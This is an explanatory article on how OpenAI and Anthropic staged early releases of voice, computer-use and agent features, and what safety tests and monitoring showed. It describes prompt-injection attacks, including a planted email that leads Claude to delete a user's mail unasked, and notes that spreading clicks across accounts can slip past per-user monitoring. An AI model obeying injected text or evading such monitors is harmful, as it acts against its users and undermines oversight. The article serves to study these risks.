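# Limited first releases of AI voice, computer-use and agent features: what developers learned and whether paying early users resemble later ones

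## What is a limited alpha, and why are some AI features released this way?

A limited alpha is a first release of an unfinished software feature to a small group of people chosen by the developer. The term comes from software development, where a company traditionally tries an alpha version on a few people and a beta version on many more. AI companies have adopted the practice for features they consider risky. OpenAI used it in July 2024 for Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk aloud with its chatbot, ChatGPT. Over the next thirteen months, OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released several *agents* (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer or on the web as well as answering questions). Most of these also went first to a small or a paying group.

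Both companies have said that they release features this way partly to learn about safety. If so, the first users provide a safety test that the companies cannot run in-house, and its value depends on who those users are and how much of their experience the developer can see. But other motives lead to the same kind of release, and the terms the companies use for these releases do little to show which motives apply.

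### The labels

A *research preview* is a released product that its developer calls experimental. *Introducing Operator* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an agent that works in a web browser as a research preview, "meaning it has limitations and will evolve based on user feedback". A *public beta* is open to anyone in a given channel, such as every developer who uses a company's API (the interface through which outside programs send requests to a model), but is still marked as unfinished. A feature reaches *general availability* when the company drops the preview or beta label.

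*Paid-tier gating* means giving a feature first, or only, to subscribers of a certain plan, whether the feature is an alpha, a preview or a finished product. ChatGPT's Plus plan cost $20 a month at the time of the voice alpha (VentureBeat, 2024), and its Pro plan cost $200 a month when Operator came out, according to *Introducing Operator* by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025).

Companies apply these labels loosely. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator as a research preview to every Pro subscriber in the United States. In March it put the same label on the model behind Operator when it offered that model through its API, but only to selected developers, according to an addition to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025). Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the August 2025 announcement of a browser extension, describes the same release as a "pilot", "controlled testing",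 a "limited preview" and a "research preview". By November, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) called the extension a "beta". Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, published a year after the pilot began, uses "generally available" to mean available on every paid plan, but not to free users.

The labels also don't rank releases by risk. Anthropic took *computer use*, the ability of a model to operate software from screenshots with a cursor and keyboard, straight to a public beta in October 2024. Any API developer could use it, though *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) described it as "at times cumbersome and error-prone". OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, the successor to Operator, without calling it a preview, although *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) acknowledged that broader tools and a broader audience made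 the overall risk higher than Operator's.

### Who got what, and when

The access rules are more informative than the labels. The table lists the six main releases. Its last column shows the first notable expansion of access or, for Operator, when subscribers on cheaper plans got its abilities. Deep research is an OpenAI agent that searches the web for several minutes and then writes a report.

| Release | First opened | First users | Price | Group size | Region | Wider access |
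|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Voice Mode (OpenAI) | 30 July 2024 | Plus subscribers whom OpenAI picked | $20 a month | Not published | Not specified | 24 September 2024: all Plus and Team subscribers, outside the EU, the UK and four other countries |
| Computer use (Anthropic) | 22 October 2024 | Any developer on Anthropic's API or on Amazon's or Google's cloud service | Pay per use | No limit announced | Not specified | Already open to all API developers |
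| Operator (OpenAI) | 23 January 2025 | Pro subscribers | $200 a month | Not published | United States | July 2025: Plus and Team, through ChatGPT agent |
| Deep research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | Pro subscribers | $200 a month | Not published | Not the UK, Switzerland or the European Economic Area | 5 February 2025: Pro subscribers there; 25 February: Plus, Team, Edu and Enterprise |
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | 17 July 2025 | Pro subscribers, with Plus and Team some days behind | From $20 a month | Not published | Not Switzerland or the European Economic Area | 8 August 2025: Enterprise and Edu |
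| Claude for Chrome (Anthropic) | 26 August 2025 | Max subscribers from a waitlist | $100 or $200 a month | 1,000 | Not specified | 16 September 2025: 10,000 Max subscribers |

Anthropic's browser pilot was the only one of these releases with a stated number of users. OpenAI did not say how many people would get the voice alpha, as Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Advanced Voice features launching today* noted on launch day, and VentureBeat could not find out how the company was choosing them. Operator and deep research went first to anyone with a Pro subscription in an eligible country, and OpenAI did not give the number of eligible people in either announcement. The prices for Anthropic's Max plan come from SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025), and the August date for Enterprise and Edu comes from the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT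 agent* (2025).

OpenAI also limited access by location. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of Advanced Voice to All Plus and Team Subscribers* reported that the September 2024 rollout left out the European Union, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. Plus subscribers in most of these places waited four more weeks, until 22 October, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode now available in the EU* (2024). For deep research, the wait was three days. In its agent announcements, OpenAI wrote only that it was "still working on" European access, without explaining whether the obstacle was legal, technical or something else.

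Andrew Tarantola reported for Digital Trends that Google had opened its voice assistant, Gemini Live, to all users, including those on the free tier, less than two weeks before OpenAI's September rollout to subscribers.

### What voice and agents add to text chat

A text chatbot produces words, and the reader decides what to do with them. Bad advice or dangerous instructions can still cause harm, but developers have years of practice dealing with those risks. Features that speak or take actions bring hazards that text chatbots mostly lack.

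One risk is imitation, since a model that generates speech can in principle produce a real person's voice, which would be useful for fraud and impersonation. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI told users it had trained the model to speak only in four preset voices and had built systems to block output in any other voice. In May 2024 the company had already withdrawn a voice named Sky because it sounded too much like Scarlett Johansson, who had declined to lend hers. OpenAI denied that it had intended the likeness. Preset voices don't remove the risk of fraud, because a listener who doesn't know that the speaker is a machine can still be deceived.

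Emotional attachment is harder to identify. OpenAI advertised that the voice feature could "understand and respond with emotions and non-verbal cues" in its notice of the delay, reproduced in 9to5Google's *ChatGPT's upgraded Voice Mode is being delayed* (2024). People ordinarily recognise company partly by tone, timing and apparent sympathy, so a lonely user might come to rely on a spoken assistant more readily than on a typed one. That reliance would build up over weeks, without any single reply that a tester could mark as a failure.

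A model that uses a computer can take actions that nobody can undo. It receives a picture of the screen, returns an action such as a click or a line of typing, receives a new picture, and repeats this until the task ends. It needs no special connection to a website, so it can do nearly anything there that the logged-in user could. In OpenAI's example, the task of buying shoes breaks down into actions such as searching, going to the checkout and paying. The company graded both tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. Before making a payment, sending an email or deleting a calendar event, the agent had to ask the user to approve the step, which is called a *confirmation*. OpenAI barred the agent from trading shares altogether. In a trial without these safeguards, the model had sent an email to the wrong recipient.

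AI agents can also be attacked through the content they read. A *prompt injection* is an instruction hidden in a web page, email or file to make an agent act against its user's wishes. It can work because the user's request and the text of the page both reach the model as input, and the model does not reliably tell them apart. In its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), OpenAI described two kinds of damage. An attacker may corrupt the answer, for instance by making the model recommend the wrong product, or may extract private data, for instance by inducing a web request that contains a secret key from the user's code. ChatGPT agent could also act on sites where the user had logged in, so OpenAI warned that an injected instruction might trigger a harmful action there. In Anthropic's own testing, Claude was working through an inbox when it read a malicious email claiming that messages had to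 be deleted for security reasons, and it deleted the user's emails without asking.

OpenAI grouped Operator's risks by who is at fault: a user who asks for something harmful, a model that makes a mistake, or a hostile website. Text chat has long had harmful requests and a milder form of model mistakes. Attacks from websites rarely arise until a model reads pages written by strangers, and they are the hardest risk for developers to anticipate because attackers keep changing their methods.

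### Observing harms before they spread

Companies do look for these problems before any release. *Red teaming* is testing in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. For Operator, OpenAI first had its own staff attack a version with no safeguards and told them to step in before the model did any real damage. It then added safeguards and had outside testers from twenty countries try to get round them. A *system card* is a developer's published report on such tests and on the safeguards behind a release. It can come out after the product. OpenAI published the one for deep research on 25 February 2025, 23 days after Pro subscribers got the feature.

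The Operator card also has the clearest argument for starting small. Because Operator acts on the live internet, OpenAI told its outside testers to avoid prompts that could cause real harm, and in some cases they built mock websites, databases and emails to attack instead. OpenAI acknowledged that their findings might therefore not capture the worst that could happen in real use. So it first gave Operator to a limited group whose use it could monitor closely, and planned to strengthen the safeguards before a broader release. OpenAI calls this general approach *iterative deployment*.

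Anthropic similarly argued that testing its browser pilot inside the company could not reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit, or the form in which malicious content reaches them. It planned to use what it found to train its models and improve its classifiers, which are separate programs that flag suspicious content.

Releasing a feature to a small group first limits the damage if something goes wrong, since a flaw that reaches 1,000 people is less likely to hurt anyone than one that reaches millions. This is true almost by arithmetic, even if the company never looks at the data. The developer may also learn something from a small release, but showing this requires evidence that the company monitored the release, found something and changed the product because of it.

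### Capacity and revenue

A shortage of computing capacity can also lead to a limited release, even without safety concerns. The best-documented case is deep research, which spends five to thirty minutes on a question and uses more computation the longer it runs. OpenAI called it "very compute intensive" in *Introducing deep research* (2025) and capped Pro subscribers at 100 queries a month. When the company widened access in February, Plus subscribers got 10 queries a month, according to Engadget's *OpenAI expands Deep Research to all paying ChatGPT users*. Free users got five in April, and OpenAI credited that round of increases to a lighter version on a cheaper model. ChatGPT agent also ran into capacity limits within days of its launch. OpenAI postponed access for Plus and Team subscribers because of "higher-than-expected demand", while Pro subscribers outside Europe already had it, according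 to BGR's *Demand For ChatGPT Agent Is So High* (2025).

The evidence that revenue motivates limited releases is circumstantial, and none of the launch announcements for the six releases gives it as a reason. Yet early access is plainly part of what subscribers pay for. BGR observed in 2024 that Plus subscribers routinely get new ChatGPT features before free users do, and when OpenAI delayed the voice alpha, some people cancelled their Plus subscriptions until it arrived, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT-4o Advanced Voice features* (2024). Use of ChatGPT agent was explicitly tied to what people paid. Pro subscribers got 400 messages a month and other paying users got 40, with more on sale as credits. A later OpenAI help page still listed agent mode only for paid, business and education plans, though in every country the company serves. Offering a feature in every region but not to free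 users looks more like pricing or cost control than caution, because a safety concern about the early stage should fade as that stage ends.

### Why the announcements seldom settle it

Limiting a feature to a $200 plan keeps the number of users low, which saves computing capacity and limits harm, and it gives people a reason to pay for the plan. Companies that each cared about only one of these aims would still restrict access in much the same way and expand it in much the same order.

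OpenAI also mixes its reasons within individual announcements. In the access section for deep research, it begins with the cost of computation, moves on to technical infrastructure, close monitoring of the release and further testing, and then makes the Plus release conditional on safety checks. Plus subscribers got the feature in just over three weeks, a little sooner than the month OpenAI had forecast. In between, according to the OpenAI system card, the company did more human and automated testing for selected risks, but nothing published shows whether this work or the supply of computing power set the date. OpenAI also gave mixed reasons for the voice delay in the notice in 9to5Google, saying it needed another month to improve the refusal of certain content, improve the user experience and prepare its infrastructure for millions of people.

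Some details of a release help to tell these reasons apart. If access widens at the same time as a cheaper model arrives, as it did for free users of deep research, capacity was probably the constraint. Anthropic's computer-use beta required no subscription and had no announced limit on the number of users, so neither premium pricing nor rationing explains why it was called a beta. That makes the company's stated reason, that it wanted early feedback from developers, easier to believe.

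Claude for Chrome comes closest to a release shaped by safety. Its first 1,000 users came from the Max plan, whose members were all paying already, so Anthropic gained no obvious revenue by keeping the others on a waitlist. It asked for testers whose setups weren't safety-critical or otherwise sensitive, and it wanted the *attack success rate*, the share of test attacks that make the model do what the attacker wants, much closer to zero before it widened access. Limited capacity may also have played a part. Anthropic gave no safety reason in its announcement for requiring a Max subscription. It wrote that it wanted "trusted testers" but didn't explain why paying at least $100 a month would make someone trusted.

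## What did the delayed voice alpha test, and what did OpenAI say it learned?

OpenAI first showed Advanced Voice Mode at a launch event in May 2024, together with GPT-4o, the model that runs it. ChatGPT's existing voice feature, which OpenAI later called Standard Voice Mode, turned the user's speech into text, had a text model write an answer, and read that answer aloud. GPT-4o processes audio directly. It answers in about a third of a second on average, roughly as fast as a person, and can handle interruptions.

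OpenAI planned to open the alpha in late June, but on 25 June it postponed the opening by a month, partly to improve the model's refusals. In the same notice, which VentureBeat printed, the company wrote that it would start with a small group, "gather feedback and expand based on what we learn". Before anyone had joined the alpha, OpenAI already planned to give every Plus subscriber the feature in the autumn, if it met the company's standards for safety and reliability.

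The earliest alpha users had eight weeks, from 30 July until the wider release began on 24 September. Many had less time because OpenAI let people in gradually. How it chose them remained unclear. VentureBeat later named one, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, but a single example isn't enough to tell whether the others resembled the subscribers who got access later.

OpenAI promised on the alpha's opening day that lessons from it would make the feature "safer and more enjoyable for everyone", Tom's Guide reported. In what the company published afterwards, lessons about making the feature more enjoyable are much easier to find than lessons about making it safer.

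### The tests before the alpha

The main public evidence on the feature's safety is OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), dated 8 August, nine days after the alpha began. OpenAI had announced the card on the alpha's first day. The card covers red teaming, internal trials, automated evaluations and a survey experiment, none of which depended on alpha users. OpenAI mentions the alpha in the card only to record that it had told the model not to sing at all, as a guard against reproducing copyrighted music.

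The dates also make the June delay easier to understand. Outside red teamers worked on the model from early March until late June, when OpenAI had meant to open the alpha. The original schedule would have left almost no time to act on their last findings.

More than 100 red teamers, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them, tested the model in four rounds. In the first, ten people tried early versions in single exchanges. In the second, thirty people had longer conversations with a version that had some safeguards. The last two rounds had 65 people each, and in the final one the testers talked to the model in real time through the iPhone app. OpenAI turned their findings into measured tests. For many of these tests, it converted existing written prompts to speech with its own speech synthesiser and graded a transcript of the model's answer.

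The card has the most detail on voice imitation. During testing, the model rarely but unpromptedly answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. To keep the model to its preset voices, OpenAI relied partly on a classifier that checks the audio as the model produces it and cuts the model off if the voice changes. In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. Its alerts were correct 96% of the time in English conversations and 95% in other languages, and OpenAI acknowledged that the system was ending more non-English conversations than it needed to. The tests used other preset voices, clips in which the model had slipped into a voice from the prompt, and assorted human samples, so the perfect score covers kinds of deviation that OpenAI had already anticipated.

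A model that recognises voices could also identify a private person from a recording. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests to identify a speaker unless the words themselves reveal who it is, as a famous quotation does. An early version refused correctly in 83% of test cases and the deployed version in 98%. For famous quotations, which the model should identify, accuracy rose from 70% to 83%. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse questions about traits that can't be heard in a voice, such as intelligence, and to hedge its answers about accents. Accuracy on these questions rose from 60% to 84%.

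ChatGPT's refusals to produce material banned in any form carried over well from text to speech. In OpenAI's tests, 95% of written answers and 93% of spoken ones were safe. A separate moderation system checks transcripts of what the user and the model say. OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech because it thought hearing such material might affect people more than reading it.

The company also tested how persuasive GPT-4o's voice was, with more than 3,800 survey participants in American states without close Senate races. Recorded clips in GPT-4o's voice shifted opinions 78% as much as human recordings did, and live conversations with the model shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a person. OpenAI rated the voice feature's persuasion risk as low.

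These tests left at least two gaps that ordinary users could have helped to fill. One was realistic audio. OpenAI wrote that synthetic speech might not capture the variety of real intonation, background noise or several people talking at once. It also had anecdotal evidence that the safeguards weakened when the audio was poor or someone interrupted the model. People using their phones in kitchens and cars would have supplied plenty of such audio, so the alpha was a good opportunity to find out how often the safeguards weakened.

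The other gap was emotional reliance, for which the card has no score. During early testing, OpenAI noticed people using language that suggested they had formed a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." It said these cases seemed harmless but called for longer studies with more varied users. OpenAI also thought that a model that could remember details about its users and complete tasks for them might encourage dependence.

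### What OpenAI credited to the alpha

When OpenAI announced the September release, it described what it had learned from the alpha in a single sentence. VentureBeat reported that the company had "used learnings to improve accents in ChatGPT's most popular foreign languages", as well as the speed and smoothness of conversation.

These are improvements in quality. Only the accents relate to anything in the system card, where OpenAI reported that the model sometimes spoke other languages with a non-native accent and that this might raise concerns about bias. Red teamers had noticed this before the alpha began, so alpha users did not discover the problem, though they may have shown OpenAI which languages were most affected or how much people minded.

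In that announcement, OpenAI did not attribute any safety finding to the alpha. It supported its claim to have evaluated the feature's safety by citing the outside red teamers, who had finished three months earlier. Neither the system card nor OpenAI's later publications on emotional use and on its newer voice models contain such a finding. OpenAI did publish a notice about a problem during the alpha, *Advanced Voice inaccessible to some alpha users* (2024), but it concerns a fault that kept some people out of the feature for a few hours on 14 September.

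OpenAI may have learned more than it published. The company wrote in August that it meant to track how well some of its safeguards worked and refine them, so its staff may have adjusted a filter after seeing alpha conversations. It would also have reason not to disclose a weakness that others could exploit. Still, nobody outside the company can name a hazard that the alpha revealed or a safeguard that changed because of it, so the promise to make the feature safer remains unsupported.

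On the day the alpha opened, VentureBeat offered another explanation, that the slow rollout seemed designed to reassure regulators and answer some current and former employees who had accused OpenAI of putting products first. OpenAI had recently disbanded a team that worked on long-term AI safety. A slow release can serve both purposes without producing any findings.

PYMNTS quoted OpenAI as saying that it had added features including memory, custom instructions and five new voices while subscribers waited for the September release. VentureBeat's account implies that alpha users got memory only when everyone else did. If so, the alpha could not have tested one of the features that OpenAI had linked to emotional reliance.

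### Emotional use after the wide release

OpenAI published much better evidence on emotional reliance in spring 2025, from two linked studies with the MIT Media Lab. In the first, OpenAI's researchers analysed how people were already using ChatGPT. In the second, OpenAI and the Media Lab ran a randomised trial. OpenAI employees co-wrote both studies, and the company controlled the usage data.

For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) began collecting the usage data in the last quarter of 2024, after the wide release. Each day they identified the 1,000 people who had sent the most Advanced Voice messages, added any new ones to a group of heavy users, and kept following them. They compared this group with a random sample of voice users. They then searched more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional involvement, such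 as a user seeking comfort or the model using a pet name. They did this with automated classifiers, which are language models given a specific yes-or-no question, and no person read the conversations.

Heavy users showed more of these signs on every classifier, in some cases more than twice as many. But among roughly 6,000 heavy users who spoke mainly English, most triggered a typical classifier in under 1% of their conversations or not at all. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth of these users, and a small number showed them in more than half of their conversations. Among those with at least 14 days of use, the signs mostly stayed level or declined over time, though a minority showed an increase. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the model or something else in these people's lives had caused the increase.

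A survey of ChatGPT users received 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from heavy users. The two groups differed only slightly. Heavy users were a little more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did. The survey appeared on ChatGPT's website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey missed anyone who used only the app. Users could also ignore it.

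In the trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or anything they liked). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that does harm.

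After Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent, people in both voice groups were less lonely, less dependent, and less prone to problematic use than those who typed. The differences were small, with loneliness coefficients of 0.03 and 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. The advantages faded among people who talked for longer each day. Long use of the neutral voice was associated with less contact with other people and more problematic use than long use of text.

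Across all nine groups, people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent, and less in touch with others. This result is the closest to the worry about voice, but the trial can't show that the time caused the harm, because researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot while participants chose how long to talk. Those who began with less social contact tended to use the chatbot slightly more, so some of the link may come from isolated people choosing to talk longer.

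The trial has other limits. It had no group without a chatbot, so a change of season or a holiday could explain why participants as a whole became a little less lonely. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. Fang and colleagues took their starting measure of dependence after a week of use, so they would have missed any earlier change.

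The two studies also had different results on whether voice makes conversations more emotional. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 real conversations, Phang and colleagues found most signs of emotional involvement 3 to 10 times as often in voice as in text. In the trial, where people could not choose between voice and text, text conversations contained at least as many signs as voice conversations. Phang and colleagues concluded that people who want emotional conversation probably choose voice. If so, results from any group of voice users depend heavily on how people joined it, and OpenAI has left unclear how people joined its alpha.

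### Could the alpha have found the same?

The first alpha users had eight weeks, twice the length of the four-week trial, which was long enough to study some of this. OpenAI could have measured how often they showed signs of emotional involvement, then measured it again later. It could also have sent them questionnaires, since it already contacted every alpha user by email.

In a small alpha, OpenAI would have had more difficulty finding that signs of emotional involvement were concentrated among heavy users. Phang and colleagues could rank voice users across the whole service and follow the most active, but a list of the 1,000 most active people in the alpha might include nearly everyone. The clearest signs came from a tenth of an already unusual group, and a few hundred or a few thousand hand-picked subscribers might include hardly anyone like them. Users were also still getting used to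 the feature, which Phang and colleagues suggested as one reason why Advanced Voice Mode, even after the full release, triggered slightly fewer of these signs than the older voice feature.

The alpha, as OpenAI described it, could not have shown whether voice changes people, because it had no comparison group. OpenAI could have created one with little effort by choosing alpha users at random from its Plus subscribers and asking both those chosen and those not chosen how they were doing. Such a study would need users' consent. Phang and colleagues thought that users should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional well-being, which is one reason they recruited people separately.

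I think OpenAI didn't need the alpha for this research, mainly because people were already using the older voice mode. Those conversations contained plenty of emotional signs, so OpenAI could have studied attachment to a talking chatbot before it released the new mode. The method didn't depend on the alpha either, since Phang and colleagues based their classifiers partly on data from the GPT-4o red teaming.

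### Voice from 2024 to 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI replaced the models behind Advanced Voice Mode with GPT-Live-1 for paying users and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini for free users. Both can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) draws explicitly on what the company saw in general use of the earlier feature.

Some of OpenAI's new tests use real recordings from people who agreed to share their voice conversations, after OpenAI removed personal details. This addresses the weakness of the 2024 tests, which relied on synthetic speech. OpenAI still ran synthetic tests for rare cases, but warned that good results on these tests may not carry over to real use, where conversations are longer and more ambiguous and some users keep pushing the model towards unsafe answers.

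OpenAI now tests for emotional reliance, and on the tests with real recordings GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82, against 0.88 for the model it replaced. OpenAI described the decline as slight and not statistically significant. The scores are not failure rates in ordinary use, because the company built the tests around cases that older models had handled badly. Such tests would normally favour the newer model, so the lack of improvement deserves some attention even if the decline is noise.

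OpenAI's priorities had also shifted since 2024. Early red teaming of GPT-Live led the company to focus on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. The model already followed OpenAI's policies on voice cloning and impersonation before any extra work. The finished system can interrupt an answer, play a spoken safety message, show sources of support on screen, or end the conversation.

Two weeks after publishing the card, OpenAI added its latest voice features to the ChatGPT desktop app, where people can ask the AI aloud to complete tasks, according to Forlini (2026, *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Voice so you can have ongoing conversations*). In the card, OpenAI had said that the voice models did not have broad access to tools themselves and passed complex work to its other models. It promised to reassess its cybersecurity safeguards before giving the voice models more access.

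## What did Anthropic's computer-use beta reveal about misuse?

OpenAI picked the users for its voice alpha and published no safety findings from them, whereas Anthropic let any developer on its API try computer use from 22 October 2024. In February 2025, Anthropic staff described how they had monitored those developers and what they had found. The worst misuse they reported was a small amount of advertising spam. Anthropic had already named spam as a risk when it announced the beta, so it learned more about how to look for misuse than about new kinds of it.

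### Who could use it

Asana, Canva, Cognition, DoorDash, Replit and The Browser Company were already trying computer use when Anthropic announced it. Some of their tasks took Claude hundreds of steps. Replit was building a feature in which Claude checks an app while Replit's agent is still writing it. Anthropic described this work in the announcement but didn't report any misuse or accidents from the trials.

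The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of AI agents, lists no restrictions on customers or usage for the beta in its entry *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*. The beta also had no fixed end. Anthropic still called computer use a beta feature in its documentation for the Claude 4 models, which came out seven months after the beta began.

Using the feature took some technical skill. Willison (2024), in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*, noted on launch day that developers had to provide the computer themselves. Anthropic received the screenshots and instructions that the developers' software sent, but could not see what happened beyond the screen, such as whether anyone believed a message that Claude had posted.

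Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* (2024) advised developers to run Claude on a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer isolated from the real one), keep sensitive data away from it, restrict its internet access and have a person supervise sensitive tasks. These precautions protect careful developers from accidents and prompt injection but don't stop a developer who means harm, so Anthropic had to catch misuse itself.

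### The case for an early release

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards its models need at each AI Safety Level (ASL). In October 2024 its models needed only ASL-2 safeguards. ASL-3 and higher are for models that could contribute to catastrophes, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic reasoned in *Developing a computer use model* that computer use might make such dangers worse, so it was probably better to introduce the feature while models still needed only ASL-2 safeguards and start on any safety problems "before the stakes are too high".

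This reasoning depends on the harm staying small during the beta. Anthropic expected it to, because computer use mainly gives a model new ways to apply skills it already has. In the addendum, Anthropic judged that computer use was unlikely to add much to the risk from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons unless the model also had the relevant knowledge. Novices might use the feature to run hacking scripts, but Anthropic thought people who needed this help would lack the knowledge to pose an extreme threat. It also saw little connection between operating a screen and the advanced programming skills it treats as an early sign of dangerous autonomy.

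The safety levels cover extreme risks, though, and a model at ASL-2 can still help a fraudster. In 2024, a better reason for reassurance was that Claude was bad at using computers. On OSWorld, a test of tasks in real desktop software, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 14.9% of tasks, against about 72% for people and under 8% for the next-best AI system working from screenshots. It completed about 8% of tasks in office software and of those that spanned several applications. With a better prompt and 50 steps per task instead of 15, its overall score rose only to 22%.

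Models have since passed the human score. Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of tasks on a revised version of the test, and the best agent system completed 90.2%, according to official results reproduced in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* in August 2026. Steel.dev's *OSWorld* (2026), which includes unverified figures from developers, ranked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max first among its entries in October, at 86.1%. Comparisons with 2024 are rough because recent runs usually allow 100 steps instead of 15. Under the old limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% in October 2025. Agents still struggle with longer work. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* covers a successor test of 108 tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 fully completed 41.7% of them, but Steel.dev warns that the company had modified the tasks and the grading.

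Claude's weakness in 2024 limited both the harm and what Anthropic could learn from the beta. A fraudster gains little from a tool that fails about six tasks in seven, so Anthropic could expect little misuse however good its safeguards were. A low count of misuse cases would not show how people behave with a model that usually succeeds. Early release makes more sense as a way to develop defenses that will still work with stronger models, such as detection systems and staff who have handled real cases.

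The beta also had to leave Anthropic enough time to build safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* (2025), published four months into the beta, reported a "substantial probability" that the company's next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025, so the beta had given it a head start of about seven months. It used that head start, and by August 2025 it was also applying the beta's monitoring method to harmful hacking, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025).

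The argument about timing doesn't explain why Anthropic opened the feature to everyone. The company could have given it to a few hundred vetted developers on the same day. But a vetted group would have contained few spammers, or at least few who would have sent spam while Anthropic was watching, so an open beta was the better way to observe misuse. Some of the harm fell on people outside the beta, such as users of the online marketplaces where the spam appeared, who had no say in the decision.

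Anthropic's case would fail if the beta had led to serious harm that the safety levels don't track, such as large-scale fraud. It would be much weaker if the beta had pushed competitors to release more dangerous agents sooner. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the beta affected the timing of Operator, which came out three months later. Anthropic's monitoring offers some evidence about fraud and other misuse by the beta's own users.

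### How Anthropic watched the beta

At launch, Anthropic used conventional defences against the harms it expected, writing instructions for Claude and training classifiers to prevent, for example, the creation of social media accounts. The beta opened two weeks before the American presidential election, so it also tracked election-related requests and steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and interacting with government websites.

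Classifiers usually judge one interaction at a time, which makes them poor at catching click farms, operations that click on online ads in bulk so that advertisers pay for interest that doesn't exist. A request for Claude to click a button on a website can look the same whether the user is testing the site's design or running a click farm, and the difference shows only in the whole series of requests. One click does almost no damage, but a filter loose enough to allow it would let the click farm through thousands of times, and one strict enough to block it would also block the honest tester.

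Classifiers also tend to miss harms that nobody thought to train them on. Staff could look for these by reading everything that the classifiers passed, but there is far too much of it, and reading it would intrude on users' privacy. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (2025), described how Anthropic dealt with both problems:

1. A language model summarises each interaction. The original may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (short pieces of text or image), including screenshots. The summary has a few hundred, and covers what the user wanted, any effect in the real world, and details such as the language used.
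2. The model then summarises the summaries, usually all those from one user. Hundreds of them fit into a single prompt. The resulting report breaks down what the user has been doing, analyses possible harms, and cites particular interactions as evidence.
3. The model assigns a harm level. Its instructions define several levels, with examples of each, and tell it to flag plainly harmful behaviour even if the examples don't cover it.
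4. Anthropic's staff review the cases with concerning levels. They read the report first. If they agree that it points to a violation, they read the interactions it cites and a random sample of prompts. They can then warn or ban the user.

Sumers and colleagues used the click farm as an illustration and didn't report catching one. In their example, the report would describe hundreds of near-identical clicks on advertisements, and a reviewer could quickly see that this was not design testing.

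A click farm could still hide by spreading its clicks across many accounts, since the reports usually cover one user each. *Clio* (2024) describes another Anthropic tool, which finds patterns across accounts by grouping similar conversations from many users into clusters. On Claude's chatbot, the tool found a large cluster of requests from different accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the company investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together, and removed them. After the computer-use launch, Anthropic ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude had operated a computer. The company used the results to refine its safeguards and act against some accounts, but didn't publish any examples.

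### What the monitoring found

The system depends on summaries of single interactions, so Anthropic's staff compared a varied sample of them with the originals, which came from both red teaming and real use. They rated accuracy and completeness on a four-point scale of yes, mostly, partially and no. They judged 96% of the summaries at least mostly accurate, which they considered good enough for deciding whether a user was doing harm, and 98% sufficiently complete. They didn't publish the size of the sample. An error rate of a few per cent matters more for catching someone who makes a single dangerous request than for catching a spammer, whose behaviour recurs in hundreds of summaries.

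The open-ended instruction to look for other harms also led the system to flag attempts to buy explosive components and precursors (chemicals used to make explosives), a harm Anthropic had not listed in its instructions. Sumers and colleagues didn't report who made the attempts or whether Claude completed a purchase. They did report that, leaving aside known red-teamers, the most harmful behaviour they had seen in real use was "limited instances of advertisement spam on online marketplaces". The attempts to buy explosives therefore probably came from testers, unless the reviewers found an innocent explanation. Either way, the example shows that the method can detect unlisted harms, but one example can't show how reliably it does so.

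The monitoring also showed that Claude regularly refused requests that broke Anthropic's rules. Sumers and colleagues concluded that the existing safeguards were largely effective, but warned that new kinds of harm might appear as the feature improved. They couldn't separate the effect of the safeguards from that of Claude's incompetence, because either would keep serious misuse rare.

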